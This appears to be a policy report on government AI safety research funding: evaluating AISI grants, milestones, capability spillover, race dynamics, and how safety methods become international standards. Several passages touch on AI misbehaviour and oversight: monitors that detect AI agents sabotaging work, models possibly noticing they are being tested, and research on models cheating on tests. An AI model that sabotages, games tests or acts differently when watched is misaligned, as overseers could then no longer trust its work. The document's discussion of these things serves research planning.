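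Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) warn in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that randomised funding trials often need more applicants than a funder has, and that exceptional scientific advances are too rare to use as the main outcome. They also point out that unsuccessful applicants may find money elsewhere. When measuring additionality, evaluators should keep these applicants in the comparison group, because research that another funder pays for is part of what would have happened without the grant.

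A programme director could fairly object that drawing lots for every grant throws away good judgement, but the objection is much weaker when lots are used only for proposals that reviewers already consider equal. AISI would have help nearby, since the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) describes a small team, partly in AISI's own department, whose aims include "bold experiments" on how Britain's largest research funder works.

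### What 60 winners and 41 losers could show

Evaluators could compare the 60 teams that the Alignment Project funded with the 41 it shortlisted but turned down. AISI hasn't published the teams' scores or the funding cutoff, but it could give them to the evaluators.

Suppose that in three years' time independent experts score all 101 teams' research for usefulness, without knowing who received a grant. The smallest average difference that the comparison would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, is about:

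2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57 standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how widely the teams' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations means that the average funded team would beat about 72% of the unfunded ones. The table gives the same calculation for other designs. The calculation for the partial lottery assumes that AISI would fund 40 clear winners, reject 21 teams and draw lots among the other 40 for the last 20 grants.

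| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable difference | Unfunded teams that the average funded team would beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shortlist | 60 | 41 | 0.57 | 72% |
| Only teams near the line | 15 | 15 | 1.02 | 85% |
| Partial lottery, one round | 20 | 20 | 0.89 | 81% |
| Partial lotteries, five rounds combined | 100 | 100 | 0.40 | 66% |

Comparing teams across the whole shortlist gives the most precise estimate from a single round, but the estimate is probably biased because AISI chose the teams it thought were best. The fairer comparisons are too small to detect anything but a huge effect. Combining five rounds would help, but AISI has so far run only one.

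Rare successes are just as hard to detect. If developers adopted methods from 10% of the unfunded teams, they would have to adopt methods from about 33% of the funded teams before the comparison reliably showed a difference.

The most basic question is how likely it is that someone else would have paid for the work. Estimating this probability, p, takes less data. AISI could email the 41 rejected teams, with some reminders, to ask whether they carried out their projects anyway and who paid. If 20 of them did so with other funding, the estimate of p would be 49%, give or take 15 percentage points. That may be too low for the 60 winners, whose stronger proposals would have appealed more to other funders, but it would still be much better than a guess.

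### Milestones and stopping rules

Officials can't wait three years for an evaluation before deciding whether to continue a project. They need milestones, and a good one states in advance what the team must show, on which model, by when, who will check, and what happens if the team fails. For the sabotage monitor, it might read:

*By 1 June 2027, the monitor must catch at least 80% of sabotage attempts planted by an outside team and flag no more than 1% of honest work, on the most capable model available to the project. If it catches fewer than 50%, funding ends. If it falls in between, the team gets one extension of six months.*

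The test needs a limit on false alarms because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attempt. The testers should plant several hundred attempts, because with only 100, a monitor that really catches 80% could easily score anywhere between 72% and 88%. They should also keep some types of sabotage secret from the team, which may otherwise build a monitor that is good only at passing the test.

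Rapid commercial progress in AI can achieve a programme's goal first, making even a well-written milestone obsolete. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award for this reason. At every review, a programme can test whether the newest public model meets the target without the programme's method. If it does, the money should go elsewhere.

Progress can also remove something a method depends on. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use if companies stop showing that reasoning. In the *SayDo* tests, OpenAI's GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for the researchers to judge whether the models suspected they were being tested. A milestone should therefore list the assumptions that must hold for it to be worth reaching.

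A director who can change milestones could replace each one just before missing it. When the programme adopts a new target, it should still publish the result against the old one, and someone other than the director should approve the change. It also shouldn't count every stopped project as a failure, because directors who expect blame for stopping projects will keep weak ones going.

There seems to be no published estimate of any AI safety programme's effects, although a less prominent one may exist. ARIA's account of its cancelled award explains the decision but doesn't measure the programme's effects, and AISI's announcement of its 60 grants describes what the researchers hope to do. A full evaluation would be premature because most of the research is still under way. But AISI should choose which outcomes to measure and contact the 41 rejected teams before the results arrive. Those teams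 will be harder to trace later, and once the results are known, it will be tempting to pick whichever measure makes the grants look best.

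## Could a large programme make AI more dangerous?

A large safety programme could do harm if it speeds up the development of powerful AI, encourages companies or countries to take more risk, or gives politicians an excuse to put off regulation. These harms probably don't outweigh the benefits of a programme that studies existing models and publishes its results. A programme is much harder to defend if it also builds powerful AI, or if a government presents it as a complete answer to the dangers of AI.

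### Safety methods that make AI more useful

Capability spillover occurs when safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or quicker to build. The argument that it could make a safety programme harmful goes as follows:

1. Some safety methods make models more useful, because customers also want AI that does what they ask.
2. Companies release useful models sooner and spend the extra revenue on more powerful ones.
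3. Powerful models then arrive before researchers have learned how to make them safe.
4. So a safety method can add more danger by speeding up AI than it removes directly.

The best historical case is RLHF, the method of training models on people's ratings. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. They were working on a safety problem, since nobody can write a formula for a good backflip, and an AI system that follows a bad formula may do something its designers never wanted. By early 2022, OpenAI had applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to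 train GPT-3. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November, and Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots the following March.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argued in 2023 that it had done little to speed up AI. He thought companies could get most of the commercial benefit by training models on examples of good answers, and that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder alignment problems. Nobody can check how fast AI would have developed without RLHF. But a public programme can avoid much of the risk of speeding up AI by refusing to fund research that companies would do anyway, because the methods with the largest spillovers are usually the ones companies have most reason to pay for themselves.

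A recent economic model gives a rough idea of how much a safety method must reduce danger to justify speeding up AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, and a month's delay reduces it by about 0.083, or 6%. So a method that brought powerful AI forward by a month would have to remove about 6% of the hazard to offset the added danger. The result is almost the same with an assumed 25% chance of catastrophe. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that a very effective safety method could be worth having even if it sped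 up AI by several months.

Spillover can also help people who want to misuse AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail may also help malicious users. A government could use the same techniques to build a more effective censor. Even so, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) opposes a halt to alignment research, because badly aligned systems already harm people and could do much more damage as they gain autonomy.

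To settle the argument in the case of a particular method, researchers would need to test the same model with and without it, as Ren and colleagues recommend for safety benchmarks. They would also need to know whether the developer would have released the model on the same date without the method. Companies rarely publish this information, but a programme could ask for it in return for early access to the programme's results.

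### When safer technology invites more risk

People sometimes take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. The same could happen with AI if developers can gain performance by giving up some safety, and if some of them are holding back their most powerful systems because these are too dangerous. Research that makes those systems somewhat safer may then lead the developers to deploy them, which could raise the total risk.

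*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this argument as a game between two countries racing to use a new military technology. Each country's knowledge of the technology ranges from level 1 to level 3. In every round, each country waits or deploys. A country that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2, a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. After each round, a country below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3, it can deploy with no risk of disaster.

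Each country loses 1 in a disaster and nothing if it wins. If it is defeated, it loses an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity, so a disaster is always worse than defeat. The model also assumes that both countries are rational and know the risks and each other's level. If more than one pair of strategies is stable, the paper assumes they settle on the least dangerous. The main results largely hold with more countries, with disasters that harm only the country that causes them, or without the perfectly safe level.

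Suppose both countries are at level 2 and enmity is 0.3. The other values come from one of the paper's charts:

- The cautious version has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing.
- The powerful version has a chance d of disaster and a 5% chance of achieving nothing, and otherwise wins.
- Each country has a 25% chance of reaching level 3 after each round.

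If both countries stay cautious, each has an expected loss of 0.224. A country that switches to the powerful version for a round has an expected loss of about d + 0.014. Switching therefore lowers its expected loss only if d is below 21%. The chance that the race ends in disaster is 8.7% if both countries stay cautious, and about 1.05 × d if both use the powerful version. The table shows what happens when research cuts d by seven percentage points.

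| Enmity | Risk of the powerful version (d) | What the countries deploy | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Falls from 15% to 8% | Powerful version throughout | Falls from 15.8% to 8.4% |
| 0.3 | Falls from 22% to 15% | Cautious version, then powerful version | Rises from 8.7% to 15.8% |
| 0.6 | Falls from 22% to 15% | Powerful version throughout | Falls from 23.1% to 15.8% |

In the first row, better safety nearly halves the total risk because the countries were already using the powerful version. In the second, the same seven-point improvement nearly doubles the risk because it leads both countries to switch to that version. Researchers would have to reduce d from 22% to about 8% before the total risk fell below its original level. The third row shows that safety research is more reliably useful between bitter rivals, because they are already taking the larger risk. This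 case is the relevant one if the leading AI developers are racing about as fast as they can.

Other models suggest that risk compensation usually offsets part of a safety gain without reversing it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a closely related model in which a safety breakthrough can also increase total risk. It calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because the breakthrough would have to work at every level of performance and the rule for deciding the winner would have to take a particular form. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to the same pace. Because they respond by racing faster, the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain is lost.

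The effect may also depend on the kind of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Up to a certain capability, which they call the safety threshold, there is no risk of disaster. The threshold rises at a steady speed g as safety research advances. Above it, in the simplest case, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The companies can't sustain a safe pace if

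λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

and they have a reason to stop racing even against a rival that never slows down if

λ > (1 − g)α

Both racing and a safe pace are stable between these limits. For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and λ be 0.6. If g is 0.3, the first limit is 0.7, so the companies race. If faster safety research raises g to 0.8, the second limit falls to 0.4 and only a safe pace is stable. But if other research cuts λ to 0.1, the companies race again. So research on how to keep more capable systems safe helps, but research that makes it less deadly to outrun that knowledge can encourage companies to do so. Alignment methods that keep working as models grow seem closer to the first kind of research, and emergency containment to the second.

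There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. This fits the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country that is behind but still has a chance of winning can be especially reckless. But companies have shareholders and legal departments, which a laboratory game doesn't reproduce. It would be more informative to record what developers do after a safety improvement, such as whether they give AI agents more permissions or spend less time testing before release.

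### How a crash programme looks from abroad

A national programme might also frighten other countries into racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument about projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks:

1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments know this and put their own survival first.
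3. A rival will therefore see a national project as a threat to its existence.
4. So the project is likely to provoke espionage, a faster race or even an attack on its data centres.

The first two premises come from people who want such a project. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the likely military advantage from AI to that of nuclear weapons. The same year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei has since called for AI companies to slow down. Defenders of national projects argue that China will race whatever America does, and that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival has the strongest reason to attack when it has no hope of winning. It may not attack if it expects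 to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare.

Katzke and Futerman think countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. But if both holding back scored only 3, the country would need to think the chance was at least one in two, and an alarming announcement could easily push its estimate below that.

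The argument mostly doesn't apply to a programme limited to safety. A grant to study why a model cheats on tests gives nobody a decisive military advantage, so a rival has no reason to attack the recipient. The argument does apply to Hammond's plan for a safety project that trains models far beyond the commercial frontier. Its data centres would look the same in satellite images as those of a project to win the race. The argument may also apply to a programme with secret defence work, because a rival couldn't check what the programme was for.

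Successful safety research can alarm a rival if it removes the leader's main reason for caution. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is 90% confident it could control a superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards losing control and a Chinese victory as equally bad, it will build one, because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk. If it were only 75% confident, it would wait, because building would carry a 25% risk. So research that raised its confidence from 75% to 90% would lead it to start the project China feared, and Chinese officials could foresee this.

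The argument that a safety programme could provoke rivals into a race would be stronger if foreign governments increased their own AI spending or security measures soon after one was announced, and gave it as the reason. Analysts would need to separate that response from reactions to the much larger sums that companies spend on building AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also divert money and time away from safety research, and make it harder for America and China to cooperate on the research both need.

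### Too much money behind one idea

A large programme could also send the field in the wrong direction. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and researchers tend to study what they can get funding for. If one funder pays for most of the research and backs a mistaken approach, the field may spend years on it. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so the programme will also hire people away from better projects. Once it has funded all the good proposals, it will fund weak ones.

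A large budget can change what a field studies, as happened with nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word to describe tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and most of its money went to chemistry, electronics and materials science, where researchers had adopted the label. Much of that work was valuable, but very little of the money went to Drexler's idea. If "AI safety" becomes the best label for winning grants, many computer scientists will apply it to work they already do.

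There is also good evidence that more money doesn't buy a proportionate amount of research. The economist Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that American government spending on research and development raised scientists' pay significantly, because most of it goes on salaries and the number of scientists can't grow quickly. He estimated that, as a result, the usual measures of what the spending achieves could be 30–50% too high. The problem may be worse in AI safety, since the field is small and AI companies already pay its best people very well.

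The best reply is that the field already depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which provides more than half of its charitable money. A government with different advisers could make the field more varied. AISI also turned away more than 700 applicants to its Alignment Project, which suggests that there are more proposals to fund, although their quality isn't public. Over several years, a programme can also train more researchers.

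Backing several approaches helps less than it seems if they can all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this possibility for several influential alignment techniques. As an invented example, suppose that five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67%. Now suppose that all five rely on an assumption that has a 40% chance of being wrong, and that each has an independent one in three chance of working if the assumption is right. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 52%. A director should therefore ask what would make every project fail, and fund some work that would survive it.

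Funders could test for misdirection cheaply. If reviewers score the weakest funded proposals lower each year as the budget grows, the programme is growing too fast. The programme should also record where its researchers came from, since recruiting mainly from physics and mathematics probably adds to the field, while recruiting mainly from other safety groups may not.

### Research in place of rules

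Funding research is a popular way for a government to respond to a danger because it creates jobs and opposes nobody's interests. Regulation imposes costs on powerful companies, and slowing down AI would impose much larger ones. A minister who announces a large safety programme can say that the government is dealing with the problem. If this reduces the pressure for rules that would have prevented more harm than the research does, the programme makes the public less safe.

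The main reason to worry is that research may be a poor substitute for time. In Gan's model, three racing companies each devote 5% of their computing power to safety research. Raising this to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A rule that made every company slow down equally would cut it to 6%. The difference comes partly from Gan's assumptions that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half grows only with the square root of the computing devoted to it. Five times as much computing therefore speeds up learning by only about 60%. A programme that found much better methods could do more. But some safety knowledge probably takes time, because researchers have to watch how each generation of models behaves.

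The American government has recently avoided both regulation and limits on the speed of AI development. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and no provisions on how fast companies may develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". The accord is a case of voluntary promises taking the place of law, so it doesn't show that research funding has the same effect.

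Climate policy offers a closer parallel. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, in March 2001, and in June announced new research programmes on climate science and clean technology. Congress passed no national limit on emissions while he was president. But Bush opposed such limits anyway, so it is hard to say that the research replaced them. Research can also prompt limits. In 1985 scientists at the publicly funded British Antarctic Survey reported a large hole in the ozone layer, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible.

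The best reply is that research often makes regulation possible, and the ozone case supports this. A law can't require companies to pass a test that nobody has invented, and AISI's findings about unreleased models give lawmakers reasons to make rules and guidance on how to write them. But the way officials describe the programme matters. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2025), Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that alignment isn't a purely technical problem that a single project could solve once and for all. They worry that describing it that way will encourage people to develop AI faster than is responsible.

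Researchers could test part of this argument by telling a random half of a group of voters or legislators about a large safety programme, then asking everyone how strongly they support regulation. In a similar study in Germany, people who were told about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere bought more carbon offsets than those who weren't. Politicians may respond differently, because they can gain from appearing to act, so it would also be worth comparing what governments do about regulation before and after they fund research.

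### Design choices that reduce these harms

The most useful limit on a safety programme is a rule against training models more capable than those that already exist, which removes the most dangerous kind of spillover. The programme should also publish how much computing power it uses, so that rivals have something they can check. Under this limit, its researchers will depend on companies for access to the newest models. This is a serious weakness, but a government can address it more safely by requiring companies to give access than by competing to build such models itself.

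Publication rules are harder to get right. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method could help people misuse AI. This would take little work, and a programme could add a question about whether the method makes models more capable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a partial safety improvement until they can reduce the risk substantially. But officials would rarely know whether a small improvement would tempt developers to take more risk, and a delay would leave existing systems less safe. Publishing by default therefore seems better, with exceptions only for methods that mainly increase performance or help attackers.

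To avoid locking in one approach, a programme could reserve perhaps a fifth of its budget for ideas that its director thinks are wrong, and have someone else choose them. It should also be free to carry money over to the next year, because officials who lose whatever they don't spend will fund weak proposals at the end of each financial year. Growing more slowly and spending more of the early money on training would reduce the competition for experienced staff.

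A programme can also pay for research that makes restraint easier. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If companies can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, they stop in time. If they can't, they may race until disaster. Methods for checking whether a company or country has slowed down would therefore be especially valuable, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dedicated project to develop them, including controls built into AI chips. Sharing safety results could also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leading country shares other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap between the two countries is in a middle range.

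Governments can guard against false reassurance by connecting the research to decisions about regulation. When a government launches a programme, it could announce what it will do if the research fails. For example, if nobody has developed a reliable test for sabotage by AI agents by a certain date, companies would have to keep the most capable agents away from critical infrastructure until somebody does. The programme should also publish a yearly list of the problems it hasn't solved. Both measures would be uncomfortable for ministers, but would make it harder for them to present a research budget as proof that AI is safe.

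## By what routes can a lead in research become an international standard?

A country that leads in safety research can get foreign developers to use its methods by giving them away, writing them into formal standards, persuading foreign governments' advisers, requiring them for access to its market, or turning its own practice into something other states expect. All five routes have worked in other fields. A research lead helped in several of those cases but was rarely enough on its own. It mattered most when other countries could check the method themselves and adopting it was cheap or profitable.

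### Giving the tool away

Suppose British researchers invent a reliable test for whether an AI agent will sabotage its owner's software, and publish it with code that anyone may use. A developer in Seoul runs it because writing another test would cost more. Customers then ask other developers for their scores. Each new user makes scores easier to compare, which gives the next developer a stronger reason to pick the same test. Eventually the test becomes the standard without approval from any government or committee.

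A research tool can become a standard because many developers use it, which economists call a de facto standard. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc as examples. This is usually the fastest route, and it suits programmes such as AI Forge that release their results under open licences. But the inventor has little control over what happens next. If the first popular test is poor, developers may keep using it because everyone else does.

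### Drafting in formal bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations based in Geneva. Büthe and Mattli estimate that they produce about 80% of international product standards. A standard passes through five stages:

1. A member proposes a new standard.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
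3. A technical committee revises it until the members broadly agree.
4. National bodies comment on the draft and vote.
5. They vote on the final text.

Each country has one vote in the final stages, whatever its size. Consensus requires only the absence of sustained opposition, not unanimity, and delegates can overrule an objection that has no technical reason. They can reopen an earlier stage only if they reject the whole draft. Delegates settle what the standard covers in the early stages, so a country that joins at the fourth stage can change little more than details.

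ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization agreement obliges member states to base technical regulations on international standards where possible. A test that a few experts wrote into a draft can therefore become law in countries that did none of the research. The main drawback is that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, during which several generations of AI models could appear.

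### Shaping what governments believe

Governments often don't know what their interests are in a technical field. Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a collection of case studies, argues that this uncertainty leads officials to seek advice from an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, ways of judging evidence, and a practical aim. The experts interpret the problem, including which outcomes to fear and which policies might help. Some of them then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes the normal one. If the same network advises several governments, those governments may largely agree before they start negotiating.

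Arms control is an encouraging precedent for AI safety. Nobody could study a nuclear war between two armed states, so, according to Adler (1992) in *The emergence of cooperation*, leaders relied on abstract models from an American community of experts. That community's ideas became a shared international practice.

Haas accepts that power limits what experts can achieve. One study in the collection, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters outside the main political disputes. The evidence for the theory is also fairly limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most of the research examines single cases and focuses narrowly on scientists. Researchers tend to choose cases in which the experts mattered, so nobody knows how often a united group of experts is ignored.

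### Making it a condition of sale

A government with a large market can require foreign companies to meet its standard before they sell there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the European Union's influence on products sold far outside Europe. Foreign firms comply to keep their European customers, and many then sell the same version everywhere because making two would cost more. Once they have paid to comply, they may also ask their own governments to impose the rule on their domestic rivals.

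The effect depends on whether companies can cheaply make a separate version for the regulated market. An AI company can easily give European users a chatbot with different filters, so a rule about the chatbot's answers may have little effect outside Europe. A rule about how the company trains or tests the underlying model would have more effect elsewhere, because training a second frontier model for one region would be very expensive. Companies can also delay a release in the regulated region or not release there at all.

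Research makes this route easier to defend. In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety body adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. The American and European governments challenged it under trade rules, and Japan withdrew it, but only when the skiing season was nearly over. A government that wants to exclude unsafe AI systems will face similar suspicions of protectionism, and it will need better evidence than Japan had.

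### Turning a practice into an expectation

Diplomats can spread a norm before anyone has agreed on a technical standard. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the spread of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade some states to adopt a practice, usually by working through an international organisation or a network of charities. Once enough states have joined, others imitate them to gain legitimacy or avoid embarrassment. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

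A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Twenty states, roughly a third of the total, had given women the vote by 1930, more than 80 years after the first American women's rights convention. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, and well over 100 signed the treaty that December.

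Great powers don't have to lead for a norm to spread internationally. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote before Britain or the United States did, and the landmine treaty went ahead without American support. Petrova, who studied the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, even argues that new norms can spread because great powers oppose them.

Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are critical to a norm because it can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines. Very few countries have companies that build frontier models, so a third of the world's states could endorse a testing norm without changing how anyone tests the most capable systems.

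Norms also need technical work to last. Finnemore and Sikkink find that a norm usually has to become part of specific international rules before it spreads widely, partly because the rules clarify what counts as a violation. A country that invents a good test for sabotage will therefore strongly influence what a norm about testing means.

### Two countries, two tests

When two countries have each developed a test, both may want a common standard and still disagree about which one to use. Suppose A and B each have a sabotage test. A shared test is valuable because developers need to pass only once, but each country gains more if the shared test is its own, since its companies already use it. In this invented example, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

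| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's test | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both outcomes in which the countries share a test are stable, because neither country would gain by switching alone. The payoffs don't determine which one will occur. If each country instead chooses at random, the only stable odds are for each to insist on its own test two-thirds of the time. They then end up with different tests five times in nine, and each gets 1.33 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other country's test.

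A's research lead is enough by itself to make its test the standard only if the lead is large enough to outweigh B's attachment to its own test. Suppose the lead makes A's test worth an extra *q* to both countries. B will then prefer A's test to its own if 2 + *q* is greater than 4. A more hopeful theory is that engineers will choose the better test. Büthe and Mattli attribute a version of it to the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli, who saw standard-setting as a scientific search for the best solution.

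Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that power decides the outcome. In radio, telecommunications and satellites, he found that states mostly fought over which agreement to have, not whether one would be useful. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as with radio broadcasting, the stronger states acted as they wished and no agreement emerged. Where states needed one another's cooperation, they reached agreements whose terms mostly followed their bargaining power. In the example, suppose A's home market is so large that A gets 3 even without a shared test. A will then use its own test whatever B does, and B will accept 2 because it would otherwise get nothing.

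Büthe and Mattli think that organisation matters more than power in bodies such as ISO. Suppose A's experts have spent two years drafting a standard before B's companies hear about it. B can then accept the draft for a payoff of 2, or help to defeat it and get nothing, so A gets its standard without being more powerful than B.

Their evidence comes from a survey in 2001 and 2002, which drew 1,385 responses from firms in the United States and four European countries. Large majorities of both American and European firms expected more standards to come from international bodies. But 93% of the European firms thought that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, compared with 52% of the American ones. The United States and Europe had similar economic power, so Krasner's theory doesn't easily explain the difference.

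Büthe and Mattli attribute the difference between American and European firms to how each side organises its standards work. The United States has hundreds of competing standards bodies, which treat news of international drafts as something to sell to their members. A European country usually has one national body, which passes the news on and settles a single position. By the last stage at which firms could still influence a draft, 83% of the European firms typically knew about it, compared with less than 70% of the American ones.

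The pattern reverses in finance, where American interests tend to win because American financial institutions are better organised, according to Büthe and Mattli's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). This comparison is more persuasive than the survey alone, because the same country wins in one field and loses in another. Their book *The New Global Rulers* concludes that influence doesn't depend on a state's economic power.

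That conclusion is probably too strong for AI. The survey covered industries such as steel, rubber and medical devices, where firms seldom asked their governments for help. Governments care much more about AI. A newer study of ISO, *The Politics of International Standardization*, finds that political and strategic factors also drive standard-setting there.

The two theories can be combined. If B could get 3 without an agreement, it would reject a draft worth 2, however early A had started work. So power determines which countries can refuse a draft without ending up worse off, and the rest have to accept terms set by those that took part early.

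A leader can also reduce how much the other country loses by giving way. Hausken argues in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* that conflict should become less frequent as losing becomes less harmful. In the example, if the country that gives way got a payoff of 3 instead of 2, each would insist on its own test 57% of the time instead of 67%. A could raise B's payoff from giving way by letting B's researchers help design the test, or by paying for B's companies to switch.

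The game still leaves out the cost of adopting a foreign method and the fear that it contains a hidden weakness. Call these *c* and *r*. B then prefers A's test to its own if

*q* > 2 + *c* + *r*

If *q* is 3, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, B will use A's test. If B becomes more suspicious and *r* rises to 1, B will want its own test again, even though A's research is as good as before.

### Encryption: an open contest and a loss of trust

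In 1997 NIST began an open competition to find a new method of encrypting government data, though it could have asked the NSA to design one in secret. Jackson (2000), in *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*, reported that the competition drew 15 entries from around the world, which cryptographers tried to break in two rounds. Three of the five finalists came from American teams, but NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Many observers had doubted that the American government would accept a foreign design.

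NIST then published a draft for public comment and issued the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. Entrants had agreed to let anyone use the winning design without paying royalties. AES was soon used in wireless networks and computer chips and included in an ISO/IEC standard.

The American government's buying power helped AES spread, because companies that wanted to sell encryption to its agencies had a strong reason to support the standard. But that power alone would have favoured an American design. By not promoting one, the United States gained a standard that foreigners trusted more, and it had influence because it ran the contest, even without the best entry. AI Forge, by contrast, requires American citizens or permanent residents to lead its projects, which may make its tests harder to promote abroad.

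NIST used the same approach for encryption that should resist quantum computers. It invited proposals in 2016 and accepted 69 for the first round. In 2022 outside researchers used ordinary computers to break two candidates that had survived for years, Rainbow and SIKE. This helped the process, because it exposed the flaws before anyone relied on either method. NIST issued its first three standards in 2024, and many other countries plan to use them. China is an exception. It already had its own general-purpose cipher, SM4, and in 2025 it invited proposals for its own quantum-resistant standards.

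The case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number method in which the NSA seems to have hidden a weakness, shows how much trust mattered. Two Microsoft researchers explained in 2007 how such a weakness could work, but NIST kept the method in its standard until after the leaks of 2013. The NSA then tried to get ISO/IEC to adopt two new ciphers, Simon and Speck. It had expert designers and took part in the technical work, as Büthe and Mattli would recommend. Delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted, some citing Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2018 the committee dropped both ciphers from its plans for an encryption standard. The ciphers were fast and needed few computing resources. In terms of the game, *q* was probably positive and *c* was low, but *r* had become too large.

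### Nuclear locks: what a rival will accept

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being used without the right code. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war, so American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the idea. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, although it's hard to know how much the American disclosure contributed.

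Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the complexity of the technology matters a great deal. The early locks were simple enough that one country could explain the principle and leave the other to build its own. Later versions were part of the warhead's design, so to give useful help, scientists from both countries had to work closely together and risk revealing secrets. That requires trust, which takes years to build. By the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories had built enough trust to cooperate on nuclear security.

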